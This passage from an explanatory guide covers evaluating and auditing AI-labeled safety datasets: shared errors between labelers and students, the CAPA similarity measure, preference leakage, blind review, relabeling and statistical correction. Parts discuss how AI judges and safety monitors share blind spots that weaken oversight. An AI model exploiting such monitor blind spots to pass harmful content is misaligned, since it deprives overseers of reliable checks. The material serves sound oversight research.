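differences = labeler's errors + model's errors − 2 × shared errors
        454 = 310 + 190 − 2 × 23
```

A model can therefore raise its score by making fewer errors or by repeating more of the labeler's errors. A model that made no errors would score only 96.9 percent, because its answers would differ from the labeler's 310 wrong labels.

Real students are rarely exact copies of the labeler. The idealized student described earlier, which passes all the harmful financial advice, is 98.0 percent accurate and shares 180 errors with the labeler. It scores 98.5 percent on the labeler's labels, three points higher than the classifier, even though the classifier is slightly more accurate.

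People can find out which of two models is better by labeling only items where the models disagree. When two models disagree on a safe-or-unsafe question, exactly one of them is right, and the items where they agree don't affect which one scores higher. The classifier is right on 287 of the 454 items where it disagrees with the copy. In a random sample of 100 of those items, it would be right on about 63, which is enough to be fairly confident that it is better. This method doesn't measure either model's accuracy, because it leaves out the errors they share.

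### "Great Models Think Alike"

To judge how far a test favors a model, it helps to measure how similar that model's errors are to the labeler's. Raw agreement is a poor measure because accurate models agree on most items anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

```
CAPA   = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
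chance = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)
```

The formula has the same form as kappa, but its chance agreement comes from the two models' accuracies, *a₁* and *a₂*. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer. Where a model gives probabilities, *a* is the average probability it puts on the correct option, and observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities would match. Two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore don't count as completely opposed. A CAPA of 0 means the two models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum is 1.

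In the example, the classifier's CAPA with the labeler is 0.07 and the idealized student's is 0.70. Their raw agreement rates with the labeler are much closer together, at 95.5 and 98.5 percent.

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study AI judges. Nine judges graded the free-text answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Each judge's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

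A judge with a mistaken belief will accept an answer based on the same mistake, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, showed this by using one model's multiple-choice answers, where style can't matter, as the answer key for other models. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

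"Great Models Think Alike" also used four small models to label training data for three larger student models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more from training when they were less similar to their labeler beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap between labeler and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, so the first figure greatly overstates how much similarity explains.

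On average, the students started at 75.1 percent accuracy and reached 82.5 percent after training on labels from labelers with 79.2 percent accuracy. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the labeler had. After training on the labeler's labels, the students were right on 42 percent of the items that the labeler got right but that the students would have missed after training on correct labels. A theoretical paper, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), also predicts larger gains from less similar labelers.

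An unusual labeler helps only if the student filters out that labeler's errors, so a developer shouldn't simply pick the most unusual one. Checking whether the student does this requires some correct labels. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed depends on how many labelers the developer is comparing and how much their students differ, and it doesn't grow with the complexity of the student.

The third and most worrying finding is that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found this when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern separately. On one leaderboard with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance, and the rate was higher for more accurate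 pairs.

### Why another company's model may not be independent

If errors converge like this, labeling the test with another company's model may not make the test independent. Several studies from 2026 support this concern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people per item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The three most similar pairs each combined models from two different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

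In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of preferences between responses, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On the safety data, a majority vote of the three was right 68 percent of the time, slightly below the judges' individual average of 71 percent.

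Wrong reference labels may explain part of this, which would be less alarming. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If three judges each erred independently on 4 percent of items and 4 percent of the reference labels were wrong, each judge would appear to be about 92 percent accurate, as these three did on RewardBench, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. As models become more accurate, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so wrong labels could also produce some of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. MMLU-Pro, one of their two tests, contains wrong reference answers, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

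A test's format can also affect its results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the main pattern shared by 24 models' multiple-choice errors was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small model.

Neither problem explains Kohli's results. The judges answered in words rather than letters, and even where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

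Shared errors are rarer on questions with a definite answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 math problems and only 6 of 198 hard science questions. In one of those six, all four gave a quantity of heat per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Safety labels depend heavily on such conventions, so they are probably more like the science questions than the math problems.

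*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from different companies may resemble each other because they learned from much of the same web text and went through similar training. Some may have a closer connection that nobody has disclosed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong.

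Using another model family can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a difference in strength mattered more than a difference in company. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

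The example dataset shows when a second AI labeler is good enough for the test. Suppose another company's model labels the test items. It catches 95 percent of harmful items outside finance and flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first labeler's.

| Harmful financial advice | Copy's score | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second labeler misses the same 180 items | 97.5% | 95.5% |
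| Second labeler catches 95% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

The ranking is correct only if the second labeler doesn't share the blind spot. An average error correlation can't show whether it does, because it mixes harmful and harmless items. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats measures such as CAPA as a first screen and recommends estimating error correlations separately for items that should pass and items that should fail. These separate estimates require labeled data.

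### Preference leakage

When a judge scores free-form answers, a student can also benefit from having learned the judge's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that produced the student's training data. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two chatbot tests, with the three teachers as judges.

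Their leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. For two equally good students, a score of 20 percent would mean that each wins 60 percent of comparisons with its own teacher judging and 40 percent with the other's. These are the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of judge to teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
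| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

These students learned from text that the teacher had written. In the version closest to AI labeling, the teacher only chose the better of two existing responses, and leakage fell to 5.2 percent. This suggests that labels pass on much less of a judge's preferences than full answers do, but the result comes from a single pair of teachers and concerns general quality, not safety.

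The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, even though each teacher judged its own student. There may have been no leakage, but the score measures the difference between two judges and can't detect a preference they share. The main experiment also had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was closer to people's preferences.

The judges mostly couldn't recognize their own students' answers, so the leakage probably doesn't depend on recognition. In a later test, rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini. On a separate set with human labels, adjusting the judge's scores with held-out data cut its bias toward related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but adding instructions to its prompt didn't help.

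In such studies, a judge can easily seem to favor its own model family when that family's answers are just better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare the families' answers. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, every judge favored its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human preferences hardly changed these results.

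### Two cases from practice

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained student models on Llama Guard's labels but did not use Llama Guard to label their test set. If they had, every score would have measured agreement with Llama Guard, and Llama Guard itself would have scored 100 percent. Because the test labels came from a different source, the researchers could find that Llama Guard missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts.

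Their test isn't completely independent, though. They chose Llama Guard as the teacher because it scored best on the same test set, which slightly inflates its score. They also converted the original datasets' categories into their own seven and never checked the result against human judgment. The researchers used the same scheme to convert Llama Guard's categories into training labels, so a student could learn a mistake in the scheme and then gain points for it on the test. This could change the models' ranking, although the paper says a mistake in the conversion would affect all models alike.

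Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, had a good reason to use the same labeler for training and testing. They wanted to know whether a probe trained on one language model's activations would still work on another's. In the safety part of the study, several models responded to 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and Llama Guard 3 8B labeled all the exchanges.

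Ordinary probes trained and tested on the same model reached an AUROC of 96.5% on one dataset and 88.6% on the other. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "unsafe" item above a random "safe" one.) The portable probes reached 86.4% and 83.6% on a model they hadn't been trained on. The study was testing whether the signal for predicting Llama Guard's verdicts carries over to another model, and these results show that much of it does. But they don't measure how much harmful content the probes would catch, because even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss everything Llama Guard misses. The paper accurately calls the task "Guard Distillation", but a reader who sees only "safety monitoring" in the abstract could easily take 96.5% as a measure of safety.

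### What each kind of score can establish

| Source of the test labels | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler of the training data | The student reproduces that labeler on new items | Whether either is right |
| Another AI model | The student also fits a second model's standard | Errors that both models share |
| People working independently of both | The student is accurate by those people's standard | Blind spots and values of those people |

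Agreement with a guard model is the right measure when the aim is to reproduce that model. A company that already trusts a large guard model may want a smaller copy that runs on phones, or want to check that a compressed version still gives the same verdicts. Researchers may also use a guard model as a fixed reference, as Bakker and Louizos did. In these cases, the score should be called, for example, "agreement with Llama Guard 3 8B" rather than "accuracy".

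A separate estimate of the guard model's accuracy gives a range for the student's. If the guard model is right on 96.9 percent of items and the student agrees with it on 97 percent, the student's true accuracy is between 93.9 percent, if all the disagreements are new mistakes, and 99.9 percent, if they are all corrections.

### Rules for an independent test

1. Get the test labels from people, or from facts that don't depend on a model's opinion. The people shouldn't see the AI labels first.
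2. Don't let the training labeler or a related model choose the test items, or its blind spots may never reach the test.
3. Trace every test label back to whoever first assigned it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found errors from older datasets copied unchanged into newer tests. A test can also contain AI labels that its users don't expect. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because some of its reference labels came from GPT-4o and Claude, whose relatives were among the judges.
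4. Remove any training item that also appears in the test, including close paraphrases. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues always deleted the training copy, so the test stayed intact.
5. Use one labeled set to choose the labeler, the prompt and the cutoff, and a different one for the final score.
6. Include harmless items as well as harmful ones, and enough harmful items from each important subject to report recall separately. In the example dataset, a test without harmful financial advice would miss the blind spot even if every label were correct.
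7. If an AI model has to label the test, first compare its errors with the training labeler's on a small set of trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 to estimate shared errors, but a rare subject needs its own sample.

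## Auditing and correcting an AI-labeled dataset

People can label a test set of a thousand items by hand, but training data is usually much too large for that. An audit uses a sample to find out how many of the labels are wrong and where the wrong ones are. It has seven steps:

1. Divide the dataset into *strata*, groups that may differ in label quality, such as subjects, languages or sources.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum, with extra items where mistakes would do the most harm.
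3. Have people label the sample without seeing the AI labels.
4. Settle the disagreements and sort the AI labeler's mistakes into random errors, blind spots and value judgments.
5. Correct the labels, including those of similar items outside the sample.
6. Record every change and keep the old label.
7. Draw a fresh sample and test again.

### Choosing the sample

A random sample of 300 items from the example dataset contains only about 6 harmful pieces of financial advice, 5 of which the labeler missed. If the developer instead draws all 300 items from financial advice, the sample contains about 60 harmful pieces, 54 of which the labeler missed.

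The developer first has to suspect financial advice, though. To find a subject with many mistakes, the developer can spread the first 300 items over all subjects and count the wrong labels in each. With ten subjects of 1,000 items each, the 30 items from financial advice would include five or six wrong labels on average, while the 30 from any other subject would include fewer than one. A second sample of 300 can then concentrate on financial advice. Annotator Policy Models, which approximate a labeler's rules, can suggest strata that cut across subjects, such as all texts that mention borrowing.

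It also helps to separate items by their AI label, because missed harm can only be among the items labeled safe.

| Subject | AI label | Items | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | safe | 972 | 180 | 18.5% |
| Financial advice | unsafe | 28 | 8 | 28.6% |
| Everything else | safe | 8,158 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | unsafe | 842 | 82 | 9.7% |

Someone who reads 100 pieces of "safe" financial advice will find 18 or 19 harmful ones. In the other subjects, they would have to read about 200 "safe" items to find one.

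An audit that finds no errors can still leave many wrong labels in the dataset. If people check 300 random items and find no wrong labels, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. At a rate of exactly 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels in a row is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of items checked. But in a dataset of 10,000 items, a 1 percent error rate means 100 wrong labels. If the dataset had 200 examples of harmful financial advice and all 100 errors were among them, the labeler would have missed half of the harmful financial advice.

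Only harmful items count toward recall. To show that a labeler misses no more than 5 percent of harmful financial advice, people would have to check 60 harmful items and find no misses, which means reading about 300 pieces of advice.

### Hiding the AI label

Showing reviewers the AI label and asking whether it's right seems efficient. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who marked themes such as vaccine hesitancy in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

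The suggestions didn't save time. Workers who saw them took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt in the main dataset, against 54 seconds for those who didn't, though part of the difference came from an extra question about the suggestions. Workers who saw the suggestions also felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the model that had made the suggestions, its scores rose significantly. The themes were open to interpretation, so the effect may be weaker for clear-cut harm. But a safety audit most needs independent opinions on borderline items.

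This could ruin an audit of the example dataset. If reviewers saw "safe" next to the 54 missed pieces of financial advice and accepted nine out of ten of those labels, they would record about 5 misses instead of 54. The labeler would then appear to catch about half of the harmful advice rather than a tenth.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers an AI judge's labels but makes them choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". This probably isn't enough, because most of the workers in the crowd experiment also had to enter their own answers and still followed the suggestions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image labels, corrects for this bias after the review. It takes the share of reviewers who accepted a proposed label, subtracts an allowance for reviewers accepting labels too easily, and rescales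 the result. Developers still need some blind labels to estimate that allowance.

*RITE* (2026), which tests how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, has a better design. Three people labeled each of 100 runs without seeing the automatic labels. The software then locked their answers and, in a second stage, showed them the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The researchers treated the blind answers as the main evidence and the second stage as a supplement. Together, the two stages suggested that the automatic evaluator's stricter standard was the main reason it disagreed with people about whether an agent had succeeded. A safety audit can likewise use a second stage to find out why people and the AI labeler disagree.

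### Sorting and correcting the mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes too. In a random sample of 300 items from the example dataset, the labeler makes about 9 mistakes, while a person who mislabels one item in twenty makes 15, so most disagreements between them would be the person's mistakes. A majority vote of three such reviewers would reduce the human mistakes to about 2. At least one more person should still look at each remaining disagreement before anyone changes a label.

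It's also worth reading the AI labeler's raw replies before blaming its judgment. A script might store "safe" whenever it can't interpret a reply. If the labeler tends to answer questions about money with a long disclaimer that the script can't interpret, the stored labels will look as if the labeler has a blind spot about money. In that case, the developer only needs to repair the script.

Correcting only the sampled items helps little. The 54 misses are less than a third of the 180 in the dataset, so correcting them would leave most of the harmful financial advice labeled "safe", and the idealized student described earlier would still pass all of it. Relabeling the whole subject by hand would be a better use of time. At half a minute per item, it takes each reviewer about eight hours.

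That isn't practical in a dataset of a million items. The developer would then add a rule on financial harm to the policy, rerun the labeler on that stratum, and audit the new labels. Like any final test, the second audit needs new items. These must include harmless ones, because a labeler that responded to the new rule by flagging all financial advice would catch all 200 harmful items but wrongly flag the other 800.

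The developer enters each correction in the label record as an override, with the old label, the reason for the change and the audit that prompted it. Finally, the developer retrains the model and tests it on independent labels, since correcting the dataset may not improve the model.

### Comparing labels with their neighbors

Software can suggest which labels to read first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, built a tool called Docta on the assumption that texts with similar meanings have the same correct label. In the simplest case, a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, and two neighboring texts carry the same label if both labels are right or both are wrong:

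```
agreement between neighbors = (1 − e)² + e²
```

If neighbors agree 82 percent of the time, the error rate *e* is 10 percent. Docta compares groups of three neighbors to estimate a separate rate for each kind of mistake, then looks for labels that don't fit those of their neighbors.

Across 11 safety datasets, the tool flagged an average of 6.16 percent of labels as wrong, ranging from about 2 percent for obscene comments to 15 percent for Anthropic's harmlessness data. One flagged label marked the answer "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books" as unsafe. The average is less representative than it looks, because seven of the 11 datasets are different label columns for the same collection of online comments. It is also an estimate, since people hadn't fully verified the detected errors, and it dates from the early days of chatbots.

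This method is good at finding scattered mistakes but fails in a blind spot. In the example dataset, 90 percent of the labels on harmful financial advice are wrong. If *e* is 90 percent, the formula again gives 82 percent agreement, so agreement between neighbors can't distinguish a group with 10 percent wrong labels from one with 90 percent. The tool relies on most labels being right, so, like cleaning by distillation, it would probably flag the 20 correct labels as suspicious.

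### Asking whether stronger models disagree with a label

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the answers of many models instead. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The audit applied it to 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven tests, some of them about safety. For each item, it describes the chance that a model's answer matches the stored label:

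```
chance of a match = c + (d − c) × S(a × (ability − b))
```

*S* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply the curve rises. A very weak model matches the label with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. Stronger models should match the label more often if it's right and less often if it's wrong, so the researchers fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. An item is suspicious if the second curve fits better.

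The test picked out 874 items, and 81 percent of them were either mislabeled or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, did nearly as well at 91.5 percent. With only seven models in total, this simple count did slightly better than the curve-based test, so a developer with a small budget can start with it.

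People couldn't check all 20,986 items, so GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind these percentages after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking but doesn't remove mistakes it shares with the other models. The researchers read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended a label when either answer was acceptable.

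Strong models can also share a mistake on an item with a correct label. The test flagged 6 of 165 expert-written science questions that the researchers had assumed were correctly labeled. On these 6, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer, which is the same pattern a wrong label produces. The paper therefore calls the test's output "a review queue and not a relabeling".

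The most serious gap for safety data is that, before the main analysis, the researchers removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't show how answers change with ability. They checked by hand the 27 items on which all the models rejected the label. On the other 1,658, all the models agreed with the label. Many of these came from safety tests, and one set of easy safety comparisons lost about a third of its items this way. Most are probably clear cases with correct labels. But if all the models shared a blind spot with whoever made the labels, the affected items would be in this group, and the test would never flag them.

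The researchers also compared how often different models agreed with the labels they had identified as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a preference model, agreed with 78 percent of them in the preference tests, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The researchers offer two explanations. The model's developers may have accidentally trained it on the test items, since they used 40 million comparisons from public datasets. Or they may have tuned it, directly or through their choice of data, to do well on these particular tests. The training data isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and a model could also match a test's labeling patterns for some other reason. Still, developers can use a list of known wrong labels to help check whether a new model has learned from the faulty dataset.

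### Why a panel of models can miss the same thing

Many teams have several AI models label each item and send only the disagreements to people. This works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model on a panel misses 60 of the 200 harmful pieces of financial advice in the example dataset. The table shows how many harmful pieces all the models miss. People never review these pieces because the models agree on them.

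| How the models' misses overlap | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| All miss the same 30, the rest are independent | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| All miss the same 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the misses are independent, two extra models catch nearly all of the missed items. If half of the misses are shared, the same two models catch 29 of the 60 missed items, and further models can catch only one more. The audit based on item response theory has the same limit. Its designers left out models that gave nearly the same answers as others on the panel, but they acknowledge that their 114 models provide fewer than 114 independent judgments.

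For this reason, people should also read some of the items on which the whole panel agrees. In the second row of the table, all 3 models pass the same 31 harmful items. If they also all pass nearly all of the 800 harmless ones, a random sample of 100 unanimous "safe" verdicts would include about 4 harmful items.

### What relabeling by a stronger model proves

Another common method is to have a stronger model relabel everything. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) thought that many labels in public safety datasets depended too much on keywords. For *Protect*, their paper on a guard model from the company FutureAGI, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck the labels of 48,218 texts and 17,004 images. Its labels differed from the originals for 20.9 percent of the texts and 20.3 percent of the images.

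If all these changes were corrections, about a fifth of the original labels were wrong, more than three times the average that Docta found. An error rate that high is possible for data with keyword-based labels. But 9,738 of the 10,079 changes to text labels went from "Failed" (unsafe) to "Passed" (safe), which could also happen if Gemini were simply more lenient than the people who made the original datasets. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of the proposed changes against their guidelines and revised the process several times, but they describe these checks as qualitative.

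The image figures seem to count proposed rather than final changes. The paper's policy was to keep every image that already had the label "Failed", yet its count includes 2,104 images that went from "Failed" to "Passed".

The number of relabeled texts equals the number in the full text dataset, including the test items. Gemini therefore appears to have revised the guard model's test labels as well as its training labels. A high test score would partly show that the guard model had learned Gemini's standard.

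To check whether relabeling helped, people could judge 200 of the changed items without seeing the old or new label. If their judgments match the new label on 180 items, the relabeling was worthwhile. If they match on only 110, it mostly replaced one set of disputed labels with another. They should also read a sample of the unchanged items, because the new model may have missed the same errors as the old one. In the example dataset, a stronger model with the same blind spot could correct all 130 of the other mistakes and still leave the 180 missed pieces of financial advice mislabeled.

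### Correcting an estimate

Sometimes the individual labels don't need to be right. For example, a company may only want to know what share of its chatbot's responses are harmful. In the example dataset, the AI labeler flags 870 of the 10,000 items, or 8.7 percent, but 10 percent are actually harmful. A random audit can correct this figure without changing any labels.

For each audited item, the developer writes down 1 if the labeler missed harm, −1 if it raised a false alarm, and 0 if it was right. In the whole dataset there are 220 misses and 90 false alarms, so the expected average is 130 / 10,000, or 1.3 percentage points:

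```
corrected share = share the AI flags + average (human label − AI label)
          10.0% = 8.7%               + 1.3%
```

This is the basic idea of *prediction-powered inference*, a set of statistical methods that combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. With 300 audited items, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Without the AI labels, the same 300 human labels would give a margin of 3.4 points, and people would have to label about 875 items to reach 2 points.

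The benefit nearly disappears where the labeler misses most of the items it should flag. In financial advice, it flags 2.8 percent of items, and the audit adds 17.2 percentage points to reach the true 20 percent. The corrected estimate is right on average, but its margin of error is almost the same as with human labels alone.

The correction also depends on how the developer drew the sample. If the sample is stratified, the developer has to weight each stratum's average difference by its share of the dataset, as with agreement scores. Financial advice makes up a tenth of the dataset, and its average difference is 17.2 points. In the other nine tenths, the labeler flags slightly too much, and the average difference is −0.47 points. The weighted average is 0.1 × 17.2 + 0.9 × (−0.47), which is again 1.3 points. Adding the full 17.2 points to the figure for the whole dataset would wrongly give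 25.9 percent.

### How labeling choices change conclusions

Uncorrected estimates can mislead even when used only to compare two chatbots. Suppose 10 percent of each chatbot's responses are harmful, but half of the first one's harmful responses are financial advice and none of the second one's are. The example labeler would flag about 6.2 percent of the first chatbot's responses and 10.4 percent of the second's. Labeling more responses would not remove this false difference and would make it look more certain.

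Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often social science studies would reach different conclusions using labels from language models instead of human labels. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then used the model and human labels to test 2,361 plausible hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's.

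The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smallest models did so for half. Most often, the error was missing a real effect. Error rates were highest, at nearly 70 percent, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The wording of the prompt explained little of the risk, but someone who wanted a particular answer could still get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result.

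Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of around 10 percent with just 100 human labels and no AI labels, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference, brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

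These tasks weren't about safety, so the 31 percent figure isn't an estimate of how many safety comparisons are wrong. But developers labeling safety data have the same opportunity to choose a convenient labeler. They can limit it by committing to a model, prompt and settings before they see any results, and by reporting every combination they tried.

### Labels fixed by construction

A dataset maker can avoid some labeling mistakes by deciding the label before writing the item. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, this let Wu and Wei (2026) build six datasets with up to a million training labels each. Every dataset consists of *minimal pairs*, pairs of examples that are identical except for the words that decide the label.

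The labels for one dataset of true and false statements come from a table of facts, and no model writes or labels the statements. A program makes a true statement false by swapping in an answer that is correct for someone else. For example, it replaces the Army with the Marine Corps in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". Spelling can still reveal whether a statement is true. Someone who knows nothing about Genichi Kawakami can easily guess that Kawakami's given name is Gen'ichi and not Angelo. On statements about given names, a classifier given only one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

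Whether a request is harmful is harder to look up in a table. For their general harm dataset, Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite requests from public datasets in the words of an ordinary person and write a harmless counterpart to each. One harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its counterpart asks about "stage money". Each label records whether Claude was asked to write the harmful or the harmless version, so it's right only if Claude followed the instruction and judged harm correctly.

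A later check of each request on its own flagged 5.26 percent of the pairs, or about 27,500. The researchers kept them all. They say most of the flags were on harmful requests that seemed too mild or unclear, and argue that these are still harmful. That argument doesn't apply to the few twins flagged as harmful. The flags remain in the data, so other users can drop these pairs. Anyone who does should also check the jailbreak and prompt injection datasets, because they reuse requests from the same collection inside different wrappers, and a single wrong label can appear there many times.

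The pairs also contained surface cues. Pairs with the word "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. Edits reduced the difference to 7,377.

Their policy violation dataset is an example of good provenance for labels with mixed origins. Each row pairs content with one rule and records how the label was produced. About 80,000 of the 1.5 million rows depend on a jury of language models, so someone who distrusts AI juries can remove those rows. Another 686,000 rows come from a dataset that lists the harm categories for each response. The researchers count a listed category as a violation and an unlisted one as no violation. If the original labelers overlooked a category, the row is wrongly marked as no violation, much like the cryptocurrency advice that was labeled "safe" because no category fit.

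Labels assigned by construction vary in reliability. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people checked 200 such labels without seeing the intended answers, and 98 percent held up after the two resolved their disagreements. Those labels recorded whether a solution to a computer task was valid, which is a more definite question than whether a request is harmful. On the tests audited with item response theory, however, mechanical labeling rules were the most common source of wrong labels. One test paired short good answers with long flawed ones to measure whether models prefer style to substance. Some of the "good" answers were so short that they were useless, including one that responded to a request to implement a program by restating the task in a sentence.

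Minimal pairs can also test an AI labeler directly. A person with financial knowledge could write 100 pairs of conversations that differ only in the chatbot's advice. In the first conversation of each pair, the chatbot recommends investing a small part of someone's savings, and in the second it recommends borrowing against the house to invest everything. A good labeler should mark only the second unsafe. The example labeler would mark both safe in about nine pairs out of ten.

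### When the audit itself is wrong

Audits depend on scripts that can fail without anyone noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented such failures in their own audit of five safety tests. They tested whether the scores of two small language models changed when they edited the test questions. Scores shouldn't change if an edit alters only the format, but they usually should if it alters the meaning.

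Several of the researchers' early results were wrong but looked publishable. On two of the tests, one type of format edit never reached the models because the researchers had updated one file but not another, and the unchanged scores looked like stability. On one of those tests, an older script could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and counted the rest as incorrect. The most misleading result was a score of 0.99 on a test of stereotypes. The script had counted the stereotypical sentence as the right answer, so a score that looked like excellent fairness meant the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time.

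The researchers introduced another fault while repairing the first one. Their new script looked for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among a model's 50 most likely next words. For most items, neither word was among the 50, so the script assigned the more common label by default. The researchers noticed the fault only when they looked at the probabilities for individual items.

This is one team's experience with two models, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log with eight entries for each fault:

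- an identifier and the type of fault
- when and how someone found it
- which results it affected
- what the wrong numbers looked like to a reader
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the fix, with a test that fails on the old code
- how far each main result moved
- whether the fault is fully resolved

A developer can also test the audit by planting errors. Before the reviewers start, someone reverses the AI labels of 20 items whose correct labels are beyond doubt and adds them to the sample. The final table should contain about 20 extra disagreements. If it doesn't, either the reviewers are missing obvious errors or a script is losing their answers, and the developer has to find the cause before trusting any other number in the table. After the audit, the developer restores the 20 original labels.
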